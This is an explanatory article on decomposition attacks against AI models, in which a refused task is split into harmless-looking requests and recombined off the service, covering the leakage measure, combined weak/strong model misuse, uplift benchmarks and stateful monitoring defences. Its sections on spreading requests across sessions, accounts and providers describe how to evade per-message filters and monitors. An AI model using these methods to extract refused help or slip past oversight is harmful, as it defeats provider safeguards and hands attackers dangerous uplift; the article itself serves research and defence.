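# Decomposition attacks on AI models: harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, and how providers try to detect them

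## What a decomposition attack is

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a task that an AI model would refuse into smaller requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers outside the model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced decomposition attacks under that name in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They focused on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude that answers questions and writes text or code on request. Companies that run such models have since described real cases. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that estimating how common the attacks are would require privacy-sensitive usage logs, which they did not have.

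### The safeguards

In refusal training, a developer further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text, often using human judgements of its answers, until it declines requests for harmful help. This happens before the model's public release. Liao and colleagues accept that refusal training reduces compliance with openly harmful prompts. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a request, an answer or both as safe or unsafe. Researchers often use Meta's Llama Guard, and Glukhov and colleagues used it to check both the inputs and the outputs of the model they attacked.

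According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most services apply these safeguards only to the current request, which is called stateless monitoring. Stateful monitoring judges a request together with earlier ones.

Much information is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Battery chemistry interests people who repair phones, and it would also interest someone building a dangerous device. For nearly every piece of help an attacker needs, some ordinary user wants the same help for a harmless reason. That user's question is a matched benign request, and a safeguard that stops it makes a false block. A provider that refused every dual-use question would turn away many people who had done nothing wrong.

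### Splitting, answering, recombination

Liao and colleagues explain the structure of the attack with a harmless project. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, but together the answers help the person build the robot. Asking them separately would be an attack if the provider had forbidden its model to explain how to build a small wheeled robot and the model refused anyone who asked for a plan.

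The builder begins by splitting the robot into questions about its parts, none of which mentions a robot. These are the sub-requests. The model then answers each of them as the ordinary engineering question it appears to be:

- A two-kilogram cart on wheels of three centimetres' radius needs a torque of about 0.1 newton-metre to climb a ten-degree slope.
- A battery rated at two amp-hours lasts about two hours if the motors draw one amp.
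- A distance sensor needs readings at a few known distances before its output means much.

The last step is recombination, in which the attacker, or another model under the attacker's control, uses the answers to write the plan that the provider's model would not write.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) puts the same steps in symbols. A splitting module D turns the task X into n sub-tasks, D(X) = {X₁, …, Xₙ}. The target model T answers each one, Yᵢ = T(Xᵢ). A composing module C produces the final result from the answers, Y = C({Y₁, …, Yₙ}). T never receives X and never has to produce Y. In this version, D produces all the sub-tasks before T answers any of them. Glukhov and colleagues let the attacker work in rounds, so that earlier answers can shape later questions. The robot builder, for example, might need to know how much current the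 motors draw before asking about the battery.

Researchers have to check that each piece really looks harmless, and one way is to show it to a judge that has not seen the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its tasks split into six pieces on average, and three guard models labelled every piece without access to the parent task or the neighbouring pieces. The target model may still refuse some pieces. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and put the questions to eight models, which refused about 3 percent outright and another 7 percent in part.

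### What the attacker has and lacks

A decomposition attack is only useful to an attacker of middling ability. Someone who knew nothing about robots would not know to ask about motors and batteries. An attacker who could already write the plan would gain nothing from the model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explicitly excludes this second case, since such a person could "misuse" any model by having it copy out the plan.

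Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who uses two models. The strong model is capable and has safeguards. The weak model runs on the attacker's own machine and complies with any request, but lacks the knowledge to finish the task alone. The weak model splits the task into requests, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. Brown and colleagues assume attackers have such a weak model because developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them. According to Brown and colleagues, open-weight models have historically trailed the best proprietary models by at least six months, and modest further training removes their refusals.

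They concede that the gap between the two models is closing, but argue that the two-model picture is useful even without a gap, partly because a weak model can serve as an imperfect stand-in for a non-expert. A provider may also run the same model a hundred times faster than attackers can on their own hardware, or connect it to better tools.

Sun and colleagues set three conditions for a task to qualify. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it directly. The attacker's local model must be unable to complete it without the service. The local model must also be able to split it into two or more requests, each of which a stateless filter should allow and none of which is enough to complete the task by itself. Many harmful requests don't qualify, because a weak model can already complete them or because their pieces reveal the harmful purpose, so decomposition attacks threaten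 only some refusals.

Some tasks have a piece that stays harmful however the attacker divides them. Jones and colleagues show that a decomposition attack can still work on such tasks. They observe that many malicious tasks combine parts that are hard but benign with parts that are malicious but easy. The attacker gives the hard parts to a strong model and the easy ones to a weak model that does not refuse. In the robot example, the strong model works out the gearing and the weak model writes the one page that contains the word "robot". Only the requests sent to the strong model have to look permissible, so the task doesn't have to consist entirely of harmless parts.

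### How it differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In some jailbreaks, the builder asks for the whole robot plan in a single prompt, worded to keep the model from recognising or refusing the request. In others, the builder starts with innocent talk about machines and moves a little closer to the plan at every turn, until the model writes it out. Crescendo, one of the attacks that Brown and colleagues compare with decomposition, is a multi-turn jailbreak of this kind.

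Jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks both end with the model writing the forbidden plan, so a guard model that reads the final answer may recognise a robot plan however the user obtained it. In a decomposition attack, the full plan first appears in the builder's notebook, and none of the model's answers has to be one the provider prohibits. Sun and colleagues use this difference to distinguish decomposition attacks from the other two.

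Glukhov and colleagues score jailbreaks and decomposition attacks differently. They class jailbreakers as "security adversaries", who either succeed or fail depending on whether the model produces an output from the forbidden set. They call the person behind a decomposition attack an "inferential adversary" and measure success by how much closer all the replies together bring that person to the forbidden answer, which they formally define as leaked information.

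Better resistance to jailbreaks therefore does little to stop decomposition attacks. A model that saw through every disguised request would still explain motor torque, and it should, because most people who ask have harmless reasons. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that behaves just as its developer intends, can enable harm without producing a malicious output. A provider could train its model to be warier of the individual requests, but the model would then be less helpful to people who ask similar things for legitimate reasons.

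The two kinds of attack differ in whether the forbidden result first appears in the model's output or somewhere else. The number of messages doesn't distinguish them, since a decomposition attack can also run inside one conversation. The labels in the literature don't reliably distinguish them either. Liao and colleagues cite, as an example of decomposition, a 2025 paper by Srivastav and Zhang whose title contains the phrase "multi-turn decomposition jailbreaks".

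### One conversation, one account, many accounts

How much a provider can do about the robot questions depends on where the builder asks them. If the builder asks them all in one conversation, the transcript contains everything a stateful monitor needs to detect the pattern, though stateless monitoring can still miss it.

The builder may instead ask about motors on Monday and start a new chat about batteries on Thursday. No single transcript then contains all the requests, though they all come from one account. Brown and colleagues design their defence for this setting and assume that the provider can link a user's requests across sessions through a stable identifier. The provider then has to keep and search users' histories, and Liao and colleagues list privacy, consent and retention among the resulting problems.

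The builder may also spread the questions over several accounts. Sun and colleagues call a set of requests that the service can associate, through an account or other metadata, a linkable group. One person's requests may fall into several groups, and one group may mix requests from unrelated people, as when colleagues share a login. The attack depends on who ends up with the answers, and the provider can't see them being combined because that happens off the service. But Brown and colleagues point out that each extra account may need a new payment method or a new verification, and that frequent switching may itself look odd to the platform.

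Detection is harder still when an attacker spreads the requests across several providers, because no single company then has all of them. Jones and colleagues pair Anthropic's Claude 3 models with open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, so Anthropic could have seen at most the requests sent to Claude.

### An older parallel in banking

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions over $10,000. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime, explains in its leaflet *Notice to Customers* that smaller transactions count too if they total more than $10,000 in a day. Breaking up a sum to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring. In the leaflet's first example, a man has $15,000 in cash from selling his truck. He deposits $7,500 in the morning and $7,500 with a different employee later that day. The bank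 adds the two deposits together and treats them as $15,000.

The rule's limits resemble the three settings above. A bank must add up a day's cash across all its domestic branches if it knows the transactions are by or for the same person, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual US bank examiners use. Deposits on different business days are not added together for the cash report. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), they still count as structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report, and banks should have programmes designed to detect them. In another of the leaflet's examples, a married couple routes part of their cash through a sister's account.

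Banks have two advantages over an AI provider. First, the law requires them to identify whoever brings in reportable cash, even if that person has no account. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could plausibly use banks' identity checks in future to establish who is behind an account. Second, a bank can add two deposits together and compare the total with $10,000 without knowing what the cash is for. A provider can't add a question about torque to a question about batteries, so it has to work out what someone could do with both answers.

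## Why judging each message alone cannot rule out harm

Glukhov and colleagues score an inferential adversary by how much information the answers leak, which is the closest equivalent to a bank's total for a set of answers. They argue that providers should limit this leakage across all the answers together, and that checking each answer separately isn't enough.

### The earlier argument about censorship

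The proposal grew out of *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper on what filters can achieve in principle. It defines censorship as regulating the texts that go into or come out of a model according to chosen constraints. The censor lets through any text in the provider's set of permissible texts, P, and replaces any other text with one from P, such as "I am unable to answer". A syntactic censor looks for patterns, such as words on a list, while a semantic censor, such as a guard model, judges what the text means.

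"LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?" (2023) first argues that semantic censorship, which filters text by its meaning, can fail on a single message. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can read an arbitrary program and determine how it will behave, so no filter can reliably sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. It also considers a user who tells the model to encode its answer in a way the user can decode. A filter that sees only the encoded text must then permit everything or nothing. This result assumes that the model can carry out any encoding it is told to use, which the models of 2023 could not always do.

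Their third argument describes an attack, Mosaic Prompts, that works even if the filter judges every text correctly. A forbidden text can consist of permissible expressions arranged in a particular structure. The user requests each expression in a separate conversation, then arranges them themselves, outside the model, where no filter can inspect the structure. In a footnote, they trace the idea to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots together poison a human through acts that each seem innocent.

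Taken literally, the argument is too broad. It implies that a model allowed to print the alphabet already gives away every forbidden text, because every text consists of letters. Glukhov and colleagues recognize that someone who knows which letters to ask for, and in which order, already has the text and learns nothing. They conclude that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case, but in 2023 they had no way to measure whether a piece teaches the user anything. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, calls for new definitions of censorship, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* offers one.

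### Measuring what the attacker learns

The inferential adversary starts with a forbidden question q and some belief about its answer, expressed as probabilities. This person may put k questions to the model and keeps the questions and replies in what Glukhov and colleagues call a knowledge pile, h. The aim is to choose questions whose replies raise confidence in the forbidden answer as far as possible. If the question has one correct answer, a\*, the leakage is:

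leakage = p(a\* | h, q) × log [ p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q) ]

The formula divides the attacker's confidence in the correct answer after the replies by their confidence before them, takes the logarithm, and multiplies that by the confidence after the replies. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. One bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

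The multiplication at the end is their own adjustment. If one attacker's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009, both have grown ninefold. The logarithm alone gives about 3.17 bits for each, although the second attacker still has almost no idea. After the multiplication, the first attacker has gained 2.85 bits and the second 0.03.

If several answers are forbidden, the leakage is the sum of the same quantity over those answers only. The leakage is therefore zero when an attacker becomes certain of a wrong, harmless answer, whereas mutual information, the standard measure, would count that certainty as information gained. *Bits Leaked per Query*, by Kaneko and Baldwin, applies similar accounting to attacks on language models more generally.

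### A secret among sixteen lockers

Suppose a provider has forbidden its model to reveal which of 16 lockers, arranged in four rows of four, holds a prize. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, so the secret contains 4 bits of information. In four separate conversations, a player asks whether the prize is in the top two rows, whether it is in the left two columns, whether its row number is odd, and whether its column number is odd.

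| Answers received | Lockers still possible | Confidence in the right locker | Leakage in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each answer on its own leaves eight possible lockers. A filter that calculated each message's leakage perfectly, but separately, would get 0.125 bits for each of the four messages, or half a bit in total. By combining the answers, the player gets all 4 bits and knows which locker it is.

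The player could ask the questions in any order, and the first answer would still add 0.125 bits and the last 2.5, so no particular answer is the dangerous one. A provider can't find the harmful message by reading more carefully, because how much a message reveals depends on what the player has already learned.

### The guarantee, and how it weakens

Glukhov and colleagues want a provider to be able to guarantee that k replies will leak no more than a limit, ε, whatever the attacker asks. They call a system that meets this guarantee an information censorship mechanism. The limit applies to expected leakage, which is an average over the replies the system might give, and must hold for every attacker in a specified set, each with their own starting beliefs.

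Checking every possible combination of k questions soon becomes impractical. They therefore begin with a system that limits each reply to ε and prove what follows for k replies when the system doesn't take earlier conversations into account:

total expected leakage ≤ kε + a term for dependence between the replies

In the locker example, suppose the provider counts all sixteen numbers as forbidden answers because it doesn't want the player to grow confident about any of them. Each truthful reply then leaks exactly 1 bit, summed over all sixteen numbers, so the total grows evenly, unlike in the table, which covers only the right locker. To limit the total leak from four replies to 1 bit, the provider can allow 0.25 bits per reply. If the player may ask a hundred questions, the limit drops to 0.01 bits per reply.

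The second term matters when replies reveal more together than they do separately. For example, one reply could be a random number from 0 to 15, and another could be the locker number plus that random number, minus 16 if the sum is above 15. The player learns nothing about the locker from either reply alone, but can find it by subtracting the first from the second and adding 16 if the result is negative. In this case, kε is zero and the dependence term is the full 4 bits. The dependence term is zero when the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, as with truthful answers about rows and columns.

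One proposed way to keep leaked information within a limit, ε, adapts a 1994 technique for protecting people who answer surveys. The system returns the model's real reply with probability t and a blank otherwise. The provider sets t by dividing ε by the most information any single reply could leak, and caps it at 1. If ε is 0.25 bits and a reply could leak at most 1 bit, the system would answer one question in four on average.

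Even then, some players learn the whole secret, because the limit applies to an average. A player gets real replies to all four questions in one attempt out of 256, on average. A player allowed to keep asking will eventually get all four answers, so the provider has to count repeated questions towards k. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the mechanism meets the limit but do not test it on a working model. To set t, a provider would need to know the most that any attacker in the collection could learn from any reply, which is easy to work out for lockers but very hard for chemistry.

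### The cost to honest users

The mechanism gives blank answers to all users, including honest ones. If a blank answer is useless to an honest user, a system that answers a quarter of the time is a quarter as useful as before wherever the provider applies the mechanism.

A cleverer mechanism might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a ceiling for all of them. They assume that honest users also want information, and measure usefulness by how much of it a reply provides. That amount can't exceed the sum of three things:

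- the leakage limit ε;
- whatever would remain unknown about the honest user's question to someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- whatever the reply tells the attacker about permitted answers.

The provider has to work out the last two for every forbidden question and every attacker in the collection, and the lowest result sets the upper limit.

A cleaner at the locker hall might need to know whether the prize is in the top two rows, so as not to move those lockers. Anyone who knew which locker held the prize would know this too, so the second item is zero. The third is also zero because every locker number is forbidden, so the cleaner can learn no more than ε. If a visitor asks when the hall opens, the ceiling is high enough to allow an answer, because opening hours have nothing to do with the locker number.

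The conflict between safety and usefulness therefore grows with the overlap between what honest users and attackers want to know. Glukhov and colleagues call the loss of usefulness inevitable, and they are right about questions like the cleaner's. They don't estimate how many real questions are like that, and the share could be small for a general-purpose service.

A comparison with data privacy helps show why protecting information can hurt legitimate users who need the same information as attackers. Organisations used to publish datasets with the names removed, until researchers identified people from combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, reduces this risk by adding noise so that no one person's data changes the published result very much. A statistician who wants a city's average income loses little accuracy, because the noise matters less over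 many people. But when a cleaner asks an AI model for the same fact that the provider is hiding from attackers, any noise that protects the fact also spoils the cleaner's answer.

The ceiling also depends on the mechanism having no information about who is asking, which a provider could change. In the formal definition, the mechanism receives only a question and the model's possible replies. The theorem would not cover a system that gave full answers to verified cleaners and blank ones to everyone else. Glukhov and colleagues had already recommended in 2023 that developers borrow access controls from computer security, which place fewer restrictions on trusted users. Such controls depend on knowing who receives the answers, and Sun and colleagues examine how much a provider can do without that knowledge.

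### The experiment

To show that this leakage happens in practice, Glukhov and colleagues had small models attack larger ones. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept only the questions that a filter would have stopped if asked directly, meaning that at least one of two guard models, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, classed them as unsafe. This left 744 questions: 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity.

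Three small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played the attacker. For each question, they could send up to six messages, in two rounds of three sub-requests, to a large model behind input and output filters. If a filter flagged a message or its reply, the attacker received nothing. The researchers recorded the probability that the small model assigned to each answer option before and after the attack. They left out questions where it already assigned about 97 percent to one option.

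For comparison they adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another gives the desired answer. Decomposition produced more leakage on average than PAIR, triggered the filters less often and took less time. It also turned more of the small models' wrong answers into right ones. Glukhov and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller experiment in the October 2024 version of the paper, which covers biology and chemistry and uses Llama Guard as the only filter:

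| Attack | Attacker's model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

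The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Decomposition did better in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.317). PAIR is also a fairly simple jailbreak that wasn't built for multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show that decomposition beats the best jailbreaks.

The larger experiment included a target model that had undergone unlearning, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Its score on the full WMDP set fell from 66 to 37.5 percent, where guessing would give 25. Decomposition worked about as well against this model as against the original, perhaps because the model had lost the answers to the test questions but kept much of the ordinary science behind them. The unlearning was also incomplete. The researchers lacked the resources to tune it, and they applied it only to biology and cybersecurity.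 The chemistry score therefore fell by just ten points, to 53.7 percent.

Many attacks failed, mostly because the small models wrote poor sub-requests. When the original question was what a program would print, one model wrote a sub-request about the value of a variable without including the program, and the target's reply was that it couldn't see any code. Other questions were about a single fact and couldn't be split, so the attacker just sent the original question again. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that missing context weakened the cybersecurity results and that single-fact questions weakened the chemistry results.

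The multiple-choice format made the attack easier than it would be in a real project. A question with four options contains at most 2 bits of uncertainty, and a small model can ask about each option in turn, while the robot builder from the previous section has no such list. The experiment shows that permitted answers can lead a small model to the right choice on a question that the filters would block, but writing a usable plan from scratch is a harder test.

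### What the attacker already knows

The measure resolves the puzzle about letters. A user who already knows the forbidden text has a confidence of 1 both before and after seeing the alphabet. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the measured leakage is also zero.

It also makes the guarantee depend on a guess about who is asking. By the measure in the locker table, one reply gives a beginner 0.125 bits. The same reply gives a full bit to a player who has picked up the other three clues elsewhere, since it raises their confidence from one half to certainty. A provider that allowed 0.125 bits per reply could answer every beginner. If it also had to guard against the better-informed player and couldn't tell the two apart, it could answer only one question in eight. Leaving well-informed attackers out of the collection makes the service more useful, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

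In practice, attackers who know very little at the start may not gain much. Across the 744 questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that the less certain a small model was at the start, the less it tended to learn from the attack. This is consistent with a limitation acknowledged in the 2023 paper, that the user has to know how the pieces fit together.

The formula handles public facts less well, because it compares the attacker's belief before and after the conversation without accounting for what the attacker could have looked up. If the prize locker's number is posted on a notice at the entrance, a player who hasn't read the notice still gains 4 bits from the model, even though blocking that leak would protect nothing. Glukhov and colleagues say they want to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, but their baseline is what the small model could answer alone, without a search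 engine or a textbook. Their measure would allow a baseline that includes such sources, since the "before" probability could be the attacker's belief after consulting them.

Brown and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) that a proper test needs questions that are difficult for the attacker's own model. They built one to measure misuse uplift, the additional share of harmful tasks that the attacker can complete with a stronger model's help.

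### Whether information is harm

A bit of information can be very useful or useless, depending on what the attacker can do with it. If the hall's attendant lets each player open eight lockers, one answer is enough to win the prize, although it leaks only 0.125 bits. If the attendant allows only one locker, a player with three answers and 1.5 bits still has to guess between two lockers. If the locker also needs a key that the player can't get, even all 4 bits are useless.

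Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies how much a system reveals about its secrets, has measures that take this into account. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) ties leakage to whether an observation helps the adversary choose a better strategy, and separates the adversary's beliefs from the baseline used to judge the result. To apply such a measure to the lockers, we would need to know how many doors the player may open. For a dangerous technology, we would need to know the attacker's skills, equipment and materials, which a provider usually can't see.

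Glukhov and colleagues leave these matters out and treat certain knowledge as impermissible in itself, even though such knowledge can be far from harmful. They test on WMDP, and they note that the experts behind it did not consider its questions and answers explicitly dangerous. A leakage score therefore doesn't prove whether a set of replies is safe or dangerous. To show that judging messages separately can't rule out harm, it is enough to find one task for which several harmless answers add up to help that the attacker lacked, and the four questions about the lockers have that form.

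## How much a safety-trained model adds to what an attacker could do anyway

Answering four-option multiple-choice questions correctly doesn't show that a small model can carry out a whole task. Jones and colleagues tested whether a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that complies with them can together complete tasks, such as writing a working program, that neither can complete alone.

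### Two models that fail alone

Misuse can be described as a game. The attacker has a set of models and a test for whether an output is the malicious result. At each turn, the attacker looks at all the prompts and outputs so far, picks a model and sends it a new prompt. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes the test and loses after N failed turns. If the set has only one model, the game is equivalent to checking whether someone could misuse that model by itself, which developers already do before a release. A second model helps the attacker only if it can do something the first can't.

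The 2025 ICML conference version adds a definition of safety. Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own, which they say is how developers test. They rejected a definition under which a safe model always refuses to produce malicious outputs. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it can output harmful text without refusing. A new model that refused every malicious request would count as safe even if it gave existing open-weight models dangerous abilities they had lacked.

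The researchers tested four kinds of task: programs with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to lower a particular user's opinion of a politician. For the programs and images, they decided in advance which model would do which part. For the scripts and tweets, the weak model generated three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the original task with the help of those solutions.

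A combined attack could succeed just because smaller steps are easier for any model. To test this, Jones and colleagues also had single models do all the steps. The table gives success rates in percent for some of their model pairs.

| Task | Weak model and strong model | Weak model alone | Weak model doing every step | Strong model alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with a flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
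| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Images, unusual poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The two models in a pair failed for different reasons. On the hacking scripts, Claude 3 Opus refused at least 96 percent of the time, while the Mistral models answered 99 percent of the time but their answers were mostly wrong. Splitting the work while using only one model made little difference, except on the images with unusual poses.

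The tweets are the weakest evidence because GPT-4 simulated the Twitter users, working from the tweet histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. The results therefore rest on a model's predictions of how invented people would react. The pair of models did better than either model alone in every setting. Its advantage was 5 percent when the tweets had to sway one simulated user and 33 percent when they had to sway two at once.

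GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts. Having experts label all 12,000 outputs of the programming experiment would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming tasks, which may have favoured the Claude models that later solved them. Jones and colleagues reply that they never tuned their attacks to score well with the judge, and that a jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large for such problems to explain. That is convincing for Llama 2 70B, but less so for Mixtral, which went from 25.3 percent alone to 31.3 percent with Claude 3 Opus on the same tasks. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had made each one.

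Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates describe only older ones. Jones and colleagues concluded that this kind of misuse will grow as both the weak and the strong models improve, but in their results a larger weak model did not always do better. On the programming tasks, Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B when paired with each of the three Claude models, and Mixtral 8x7B did worse than the smaller Mistral 7B.

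### Misuse uplift

The highest success rate on the programming tasks was 49.7 percent, from Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus. But Mistral 7B had completed 24.3 percent of the tasks by itself, and Claude can't take the blame for those. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the measure of what the strong model adds is misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the attacker's own model completes alone. On the programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus gave an attacker with Mistral 7B an uplift of 25.4 percentage points. An attacker with Llama 2 70B succeeded less often but got 40.7 points of uplift, while one with Mixtral 8x7B got only 6.

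Most older tests of harmful requests can't measure uplift because they are too easy. Brown and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solves over 90 percent of the widely used HarmBench test with minimal prompting, so a stronger model can add at most 10 percentage points. Even if a jailbreak got a stronger model to answer every HarmBench request, for an attack success rate of 100 percent, the attacker would be hardly better off than with Qwen2.5-7B, which is free to download.

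A different problem with WMDP is that safety-trained models answer its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of them when Brown and colleagues asked directly, so an attacker wouldn't need to split them. This is an objection to the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, who used WMDP questions that a guard model had flagged. Splitting got those questions past a filter, but the model behind the filter would probably have answered them whole.

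Brown and colleagues similarly complain that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the published examples of the earlier hacking tasks. Claude 3 Opus had refused nearly all such tasks in 2024, so a task that qualifies for an uplift test against one model may not qualify against its successor.

### Building a harder test

A task that can measure uplift has to be one that the strong model refuses and the weak model can't do, as Sun and colleagues require. The strong model must also be able to do it when nothing holds it back, or there would be no help to extract. Brown and colleagues built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to produce such questions automatically. It starts from WMDP's biology questions and works in four steps:

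1. GPT-4.1 rewrites each question into a more dangerous and more difficult one.
2. Several strong models without refusals answer the new question, and it stays only if they all agree.
3. It then goes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stays only if Claude refuses.
4. Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B try it in five runs, and it stays only if at least four of the answers are wrong.

Of about 4,800 candidate questions, 4,042 passed the agreement check, Claude refused 1,227 of those, and 50 remained at the end. The starting figure is uncertain because an appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates. Brown and colleagues release the questions only to researchers who apply for access. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way.

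The last step removed about 96 percent of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. Guessing can't explain a cut that large, because a model guessing among four options would get at least two out of five right only about 37 percent of the time. Weak open-weight models could already pick the right answer fairly often on most of the refused questions, at least when they saw the options. Brown and colleagues also tried other starting points, such as difficult questions that weren't dual-use and requests from standard jailbreak tests, but found nothing that was both hard enough and refused.

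### What splitting gained

In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with four jailbreaks, three that use a single prompt and the multi-turn Crescendo. They tested two versions of decomposition, one from earlier work and a stronger one of their own, which used more sub-requests and a splitting model with extra training on harmless exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-requests and recombined the answers. They let each attack send the strong model up to 12 messages per question and generally ran it five times.

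The table shows the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each attack got right. Brown and colleagues added GPT-5 in a later version of the paper.

| Strong model | Best jailbreak | Stronger decomposition attack | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 18.7 | 50.6 | +31.9 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 68.8 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 74.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 46.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 65.6 | −1.7 |
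| o3-mini | 86.1 | 81.2 | −4.9 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 64.0 | −12.0 |

Splitting had its largest advantage over the jailbreaks on the models that most firmly refused the whole question. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions, so it answered 1.3 percent correctly. OpenAI's o3 refused over 90 percent. In contrast, o3-mini answered 77.7 percent correctly when asked directly, so an attacker had little reason to use splitting or a jailbreak. Splitting raised that score by 3.5 percentage points, or less than two questions out of 50.

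Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit the pattern well. It also refused over 90 percent of the questions, but in Brown and colleagues' 2025 table, one of the jailbreaks did slightly better on it than decomposition. They still count it among the models on which decomposition did best.

The pattern seems to arise because jailbreaks fail more often as models get better at refusing, whereas a decomposition attack never shows the model the forbidden question. The cybersecurity results fit this explanation, since models refused far fewer of those questions when asked directly and the uplift was smaller.

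The uplift formula ranks the models differently from the table's last column. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the uplift from splitting was roughly 26 points with GPT-5 and 56 points with o3-mini, an older and smaller model. GPT-5 presumably had at least as much knowledge of biology, so its safeguards probably still blocked some of the pieces. GPT-5's refusal training didn't stop the attack, but the attacker gained less from it than from o3-mini, which barely refused.

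The comparison with jailbreaks is also biased in favor of decomposition. A failed jailbreak scores nothing because the strong model refuses, while in a failed decomposition attack the weak model still picks one of the four options and is right about a quarter of the time. The best jailbreak on GPT-5 scored 18.7 percent, which is worse than guessing. If the jailbreaker guessed after every refusal, the score could rise to as much as 39 percent (18.7 plus a quarter of the remaining 81.3), which would cut decomposition's lead from 32 points to about 12.

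Brown and colleagues cut the jailbreaks down to fit the limit of 12 messages. That keeps the comparison fair in the number of messages, but someone determined to jailbreak a model can send many more.

### Where the gain comes from

People and language models often solve hard problems by breaking them up. Splitting might therefore raise scores by improving the reasoning, whether or not the strong model refuses anything. In that case the results would be weak evidence about safeguards.

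To check this, Brown and colleagues ran the attack on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model, here GPT-4.1, did not refuse. Splitting the questions gave lower accuracy than asking them directly. On the refused BSD questions, with Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model, accuracy rose with the number of sub-requests. They conclude that the attack's gains come from the content of the strong model's answers, and not from splitting being a better way to answer questions in general.

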